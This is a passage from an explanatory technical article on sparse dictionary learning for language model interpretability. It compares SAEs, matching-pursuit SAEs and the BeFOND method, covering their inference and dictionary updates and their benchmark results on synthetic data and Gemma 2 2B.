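Leask and colleagues do not recommend replacing existing SAEs with ITDA for interpreting a single model. They suggest ITDA when training SAEs would be too expensive, such as for very large models or for studies that need a separate dictionary for every layer and training checkpoint.

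## Training a dictionary with iterative codes

DB-KSVD runs its sequential steps on CPUs, and ITDA never updates its atoms. Other methods keep the training loop of an SAE, with shuffled batches and many small dictionary updates on a GPU, but drop the encoder and compute each code iteratively, using the dictionary. Researchers computed codes for language model activations this way before they used SAEs. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun used FISTA in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* to write a transformer's activations as sums of learned directions, which they called transformer factors. Olshausen, whose 1996 experiments on photographs began this line of work, is also a co-author of BeFOND, a recent method.

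### The training loop without an encoder

The simplest version changes only one part of SAE training. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It runs a solver, such as matching pursuit or FISTA, on the current dictionary to get the codes.
2. It subtracts the reconstructions from the activations to get the residuals.
3. It holds the codes fixed and moves each atom in the direction that reduces the squared error.
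4. It rescales the atoms to length one and discards the batch.

Step 3 ignores how the codes would change with the dictionary. With the L1 penalty and an exact solver, this doesn't affect the gradient, because at the best code a small change to the code leaves the loss the same to first order. The program therefore doesn't have to differentiate through the solver's iterations, which would mean storing all of them. In the worked example, one table of codes for 4,096 activations takes 2.1 gigabytes, so storing a hundred iterations would take more than 200. Matching pursuit doesn't return the best code, so ignoring the change in the codes gives only an approximate gradient there.

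*LLM Inference in a Flash!* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to compress attention caches. As a language model generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token at each attention layer, so the cache grows with the length of the text. The method is designed for running models on flash memory, which is large but wears out with frequent writes. It keeps a fixed dictionary in flash and writes only a short sparse code for each key and value.

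Zhao and colleagues ruled out K-SVD for learning the dictionary because it would take too much computation at the scale of language model activations. In preliminary experiments with SAEs, they found that training the encoder and decoder together could be unstable and reconstructed poorly when the codes had to be very sparse. They instead train only the decoder and compute the codes with a variant of matching pursuit that never picks the same atom twice. The same procedure later encodes the cache while the model runs. They report that their whole system, which also converts the model's arithmetic to integers, reduces cache traffic 15-fold on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with a limited loss of accuracy. This is a good test of reconstruction, which is all a compressed cache needs, but it doesn't show whether the atoms match features.

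### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which Valérie Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to interpretability. Its encoder uses matching pursuit, which subtracts each chosen atom's contribution and then scores all the atoms again. In the earlier example with three atoms at angles of 120 degrees, when features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, an ordinary one-pass encoder returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. Matching pursuit also gives the first atom a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, but the second atom's score then rises to $\tfrac34$, and the squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the one-pass encoder.

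Since each pick is final, a user can stop early and still have a valid code with fewer atoms, so one trained MP-SAE works at several levels of sparsity. However, encoding takes $k$ sequential passes through the dictionary, or 40 in the worked example.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* summarises a 2025 evaluation by Chanin on Gemma 2 2B, in which MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than the SAEs he compared them with but did worse on sparse probing and took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical interpretability. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, likewise note that picking atoms in sequence has not improved sparse probing or feature absorption. One possible reason is that the objective rewards feature absorption, and a stronger solver may be better at exploiting this.

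Other results also show that better inference doesn't always produce better features. The BeFOND paper describes tests by Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) in which extra ISTA steps after a trained encoder improved reconstruction but hardly changed the probing scores of one type of SAE. On Gemma, replacing the encoder with ISTA made a TopK SAE more likely to split a concept among several atoms. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, however, iterative codes made the probes more selective and generally improved the results of interventions on atoms. Sun, Wang and Hu designed LocA-SAE to get the benefits of iteration from several groups of one-pass encoders. It removed dead atoms on Gemma but scored below a standard SAE on the same probes.

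Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues improve an SAE's probing results without any iteration. Their encoder applies a learned linear transformation to the activation and then takes only the first step of matching pursuit, for all atoms at once. This needs as much computation as a TopK SAE. They report better SAEBench results than the available SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, but only marginal gains on a second probing benchmark.

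### How BeFOND infers a code

BeFOND treats each atom as a switch. Its model of an activation is

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\},$$

where atom $j$ is on with a prior probability that the method learns. Since a switch has no strength, the length of an atom sets how much it contributes, and the atoms no longer have length one. A feature that varies widely in strength fits this model poorly, because one atom can represent only one level.

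Finding the exact probability that each atom is on would require a sum over all $2^m$ combinations. BeFOND instead keeps a separate estimate $q_j$ for each atom and improves the estimates together. It works with the log-odds $\ell_j = \ln\big(q_j/(1 - q_j)\big)$, which change according to

$$\frac{d\ell_i}{dt} = d_i^\top x \;-\; \tfrac12 \lVert d_i\rVert^2 \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, q_j \;-\; \beta\,(\ell_i - \ell_i^{\text{ref}})$$

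when the noise has variance 1. The first three terms add up to the amount by which switching atom $i$ on would reduce half the squared error, given what the other atoms already explain. The third term makes atoms compete: if atom $j$ overlaps positively with atom $i$, then the more probable $j$ becomes, the lower the score of $i$. The last term pulls the estimate back toward a reference value, initially the prior, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

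The rule is a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters. It cancels the factor $q_i(1 - q_i)$ that would multiply the whole expression in an ordinary gradient on the log-odds. With that factor, the log-odds of an atom with probability 0.001 would move about a thousand times more slowly.

The paper's example is a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could explain. The two measurements are the wetness of the lawn and of the roof. Rain has the atom $(2, 3)$ and the sprinkler $(2, 0)$, each has a prior probability of 0.1, and the noise variance is 1.1025, which divides every inner product. Suppose the activation is $(2, 3)$, so that both are wet. With $\beta = 1$ and the reference fixed at the prior, the sprinkler's log-odds settle at

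$$-2.20 + 1.81 - 3.63\,q_{\text{rain}}.$$

If rain were ruled out, this would give the sprinkler a probability of 0.41. The wet roof makes rain 97 percent probable, so the sprinkler's probability falls to 0.02. The exact answer is 0.033, and the best encoder that scores each atom from a single projection of the input gives 0.064. When the roof gives no evidence either way, the exact probability is 0.29, while BeFOND gives 0.23 and the encoder gives 0.14. Over all inputs, the average divergence from the exact probabilities is 0.0085 for BeFOND and 0.0216 for the encoder.

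Unlike this calculation, BeFOND in practice takes its current estimates as the new reference after each iteration, which removes the pull toward the original prior. With $\beta = 1$, the sprinkler's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.32, then to 0.08 and 0.01, while the probability of rain approaches 1. Each iteration counts the same evidence again, so this is not ordinary Bayesian conditioning on one observation, as the paper acknowledges. The proof that BeFOND's inference is better on average than every single-projection encoder applies to the version with a fixed reference, and it requires that the atoms not overlap too strongly for the noise level.

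A program can compute $Dq$ first and then multiply by $D^\top$, so the competition term doesn't require forming the $m$ by $m$ Gram matrix. Each iteration takes two matrix-vector products of $dm$ multiplications each, as in FISTA.

### How BeFOND updates the dictionary

An earlier version of the method learned its dictionary by backpropagating through all the inference steps. BeFOND holds the final estimates fixed, which leaves a least-squares problem with a known solution. The update is

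$$D \leftarrow D + \eta\,\big(\langle x q^\top\rangle - D E\big)\,P^{-1}, \qquad E = \big\langle q q^\top + \mathrm{diag}\big(q_j(1 - q_j)\big)\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets average over the batch. $E$ contains the second moments of the inferred codes, and $P$ has the same form but uses the reference probabilities. The multiplication by $P^{-1}$ corrects for how often atoms fire, like the preconditioning in Picozzi's method, and the correction is exact if $P$ equals $E$. In training the two are only roughly equal. If they differ by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ in every direction, a suitably weighted measure of the error shrinks at no less than $1 - \varepsilon$ times the ideal rate.

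$P$ is an $m$ by $m$ matrix, yet the program never has to write it out. When all the activations share one set of reference probabilities $\pi$, it is a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, with entries $\pi_j(1 - \pi_j)$, plus the rank-one matrix $\pi\pi^\top$. A standard formula then gives the inverse applied to any vector $v$:

$$P^{-1}v = \Lambda^{-1}v - \frac{\pi^\top\Lambda^{-1}v}{1 + \pi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\pi}\,\Lambda^{-1}\pi .$$

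This takes a few multiplications per atom. The two vectors it needs occupy about a megabyte in the worked example, compared with 69 gigabytes for a full matrix. The diagonal also makes $P$ invertible without an added constant, because an on/off code has some variance unless its probability is exactly 0 or 1.

During training, however, each activation usually has its own reference by the last iteration, so the averaged matrix is a diagonal plus a part whose rank can be as large as the batch. In that case BeFOND stores the table of reference probabilities, which takes 2.1 gigabytes for a batch of 4,096 in the worked example. It uses the Woodbury identity up to a rank of 1,024 and an iterative solver above that. The displayed formula also covers only one small step. The program follows the exact update over a longer interval by approximating a matrix exponential, and each term of the approximation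 needs another solve. The correction therefore saves a lot of memory but still takes considerable time.

Dead atoms are less of a problem than in an SAE because an estimate $q_j$ is never exactly zero. Every atom therefore gets some gradient from every activation, and the correction enlarges that gradient.

### Results on synthetic data

The BeFOND experiments used 768-dimensional SynthSAEBench activations with 16,384 true features, and each method had 16,384 atoms. The first six rows of the table are averages over three seeds. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the number of nonzeros for a whole batch instead of for each activation. The mean-field method is also iterative and uses on/off codes, but it trains its dictionary with Adam.

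| Method | Average cosine with true features | F1 on the rarest quarter of features | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.536 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.483 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.583 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| MP-SAE | 0.813 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.726 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK SAE, improved recipe, one seed | 0.812 | 0.585 | 504 |
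| JumpReLU SAE, improved recipe, one seed | 0.861 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka SAE, improved recipe, one seed | 0.841 | 0.846 | 495 |

The last three rows give results for the same kinds of SAE trained with measures against dead atoms, a falling learning rate and a retuned number of nonzeros. These changes raised the JumpReLU SAE's cosine from 0.48 to 0.86 and reduced BeFOND's lead over the best of the three kinds from 0.32 to 0.04. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor tuning. The MP-SAE, which was not retuned, trails BeFOND by 0.08. BeFOND still does clearly better on rare features, 0.95 against 0.85.

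The benchmark's firing probabilities go down to 0.0005, so even the rarest feature should appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million training examples. BeFOND learned infrequent features faster than the SAEs did, but the test doesn't show whether it can learn features from a few hundred appearances.

Another experiment used 4,096 atoms for every method and varied the number of dimensions, because fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. Going from 768 to 256 dimensions, the BatchTopK SAE's cosine fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the MP-SAE's fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. BeFOND had the highest score throughout, staying at about 0.8 down to 384 dimensions. In separate runs at 256 dimensions with matched settings, it scored 0.28 without any interaction between atoms and 0.69 with the suppression alone, which is direct evidence that the competition term matters when atoms overlap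 heavily.

These tests also give strong evidence for the dictionary correction. With natural gradients for both codes and dictionary, BeFOND reached a cosine of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Two versions that used ordinary gradients for the dictionary were still below that after 100,000. However, ordinary gradients are a weak baseline, since SAEs are trained with Adam. The mean-field method, which uses Adam, reached 0.78, much closer to BeFOND's 0.90.

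### Results on Gemma 2 2B

BeFOND learned dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms from the layer 12 activations of Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens. The table compares them with SAEs trained for the comparison on the same number of tokens, and with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 4 billion tokens at the smallest width and 8 billion at the others. It shows single-atom accuracy on 113 probing tasks and the attribute disentanglement score from RAVEL. For each kind of SAE, it gives the best result over the sparsity settings compared.

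| Atoms | Measure | BeFOND, 50M tokens | Best SAE, 50M tokens | Best Gemma Scope SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Probing | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| | Disentanglement | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.749 |
| 65,536 | Probing | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| | Disentanglement | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.749 |
| 131,072 | Probing | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| | Disentanglement | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.749 |
| 524,288 | Probing | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
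| | Disentanglement | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.756 |

The disentanglement result is the stronger one. BeFOND leads at every width, by up to 0.08, and the smallest difference Chanin found reliable for this measure was 0.004. Unlike sparse probing, the measure also tests the atoms themselves. However, disentanglement tends to improve with more nonzeros, and the comparison lists the number of nonzeros for the SAEs but not for BeFOND, so part of the lead could come from denser codes.

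BeFOND's probing gains are small. Gemma Scope's best SAEs score slightly higher than BeFOND at the two smallest widths, and with five atoms instead of one, BeFOND and the newly trained SAEs differ by at most a few thousandths. BeFOND keeps improving as the dictionary grows, while the new SAEs gain only about 0.006 between the smallest and largest widths.

Iterative codes alone did not produce these gains. The mean-field method, with 20 iterations per activation, did worse than the BatchTopK SAE on both measures at all four widths, and its disentanglement score at 524,288 atoms was only 0.685. BeFOND got its best probing scores within the first few iterations, though disentanglement generally improved with more. Together with the MP-SAE results, this suggests that BeFOND's advantage on Gemma comes mainly from how it trains its dictionary, although the two iterative methods also differ in other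 ways.

### Fewer tokens and more computation

The thousandfold saving in tokens mentioned earlier is for matching Gemma Scope's score on single-atom probing with 524,288 atoms, which took about 6 million tokens against Gemma Scope's 8 billion. The saving is correct as a count of training tokens, but it has three qualifications.

The target was easy to reach. Gemma Scope scores lower with 524,288 atoms (0.774) than with 131,072 (0.781). One likely reason is that its densest SAE at the larger width has only 227 nonzeros per code, and at every Gemma Scope width the probing score rises with the number of nonzeros. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that BeFOND's developers trained on 50 million tokens also reached 0.774, so the last 7.95 billion tokens added little that this score measures.

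BeFOND used more than 6 million tokens in total, because it first whitened the activations (rescaled them to have equal variance in every direction) using statistics estimated from 500 million tokens. These statistics form a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix, which could probably be estimated from far fewer tokens.

And each token takes more computation. BeFOND ran an average of 16 iterations per activation in training, with a maximum of 100, and 10 in the tests on Gemma. Its developers timed one run of each method over the first million tokens on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with the activations already loaded:

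| Atoms | BeFOND | BatchTopK SAE | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33 s | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| 65,536 | 119 s | 9.2 s | 10 s |
| 131,072 | 235 s | 18 s | 20 s |
| 524,288 | 989 s | 70 s | 78 s |

BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long per token as the SAE. At these speeds, it needs about 100 minutes for the 6 million tokens at the largest width. A BatchTopK SAE would need six and a half days for 8 billion tokens, so BeFOND's run is about 95 times shorter, though it uses over a thousand times fewer tokens. BeFOND saves no time compared with the SAEs that reached the same score on 50 million tokens, because the BatchTopK run takes about an hour. In the worked example with 131,072 atoms, a full pass of BeFOND through 8 billion activations would take about three weeks on these GPUs.

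The iterations may not be the main problem, since the mean-field method ran 20 of them per activation and took only about a tenth longer than the SAE at most widths. The comparison is rough because the mean-field program uses a different software framework and smaller batches. If it holds, much of BeFOND's extra time goes into solving for the dictionary update and fitting the prior, which better code could speed up.

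Needing fewer tokens, as ITDA does, is still valuable for very large language models because the language model's own computation, which the timings leave out, grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Fewer tokens also take less storage, so six million activations from Gemma 2 2B take up only 55 gigabytes.

All the BeFOND results come from the team that developed it. The paper's co-authors include Chanin, who also worked on SynthSAEBench and SAEBench, and Thomas Fel, one of the developers of the MP-SAE. The MP-SAE's weak probing scores on Gemma, by contrast, came from someone outside the group that invented it. The BeFOND paper appeared in October 2026 with its code, data and trained dictionaries, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.
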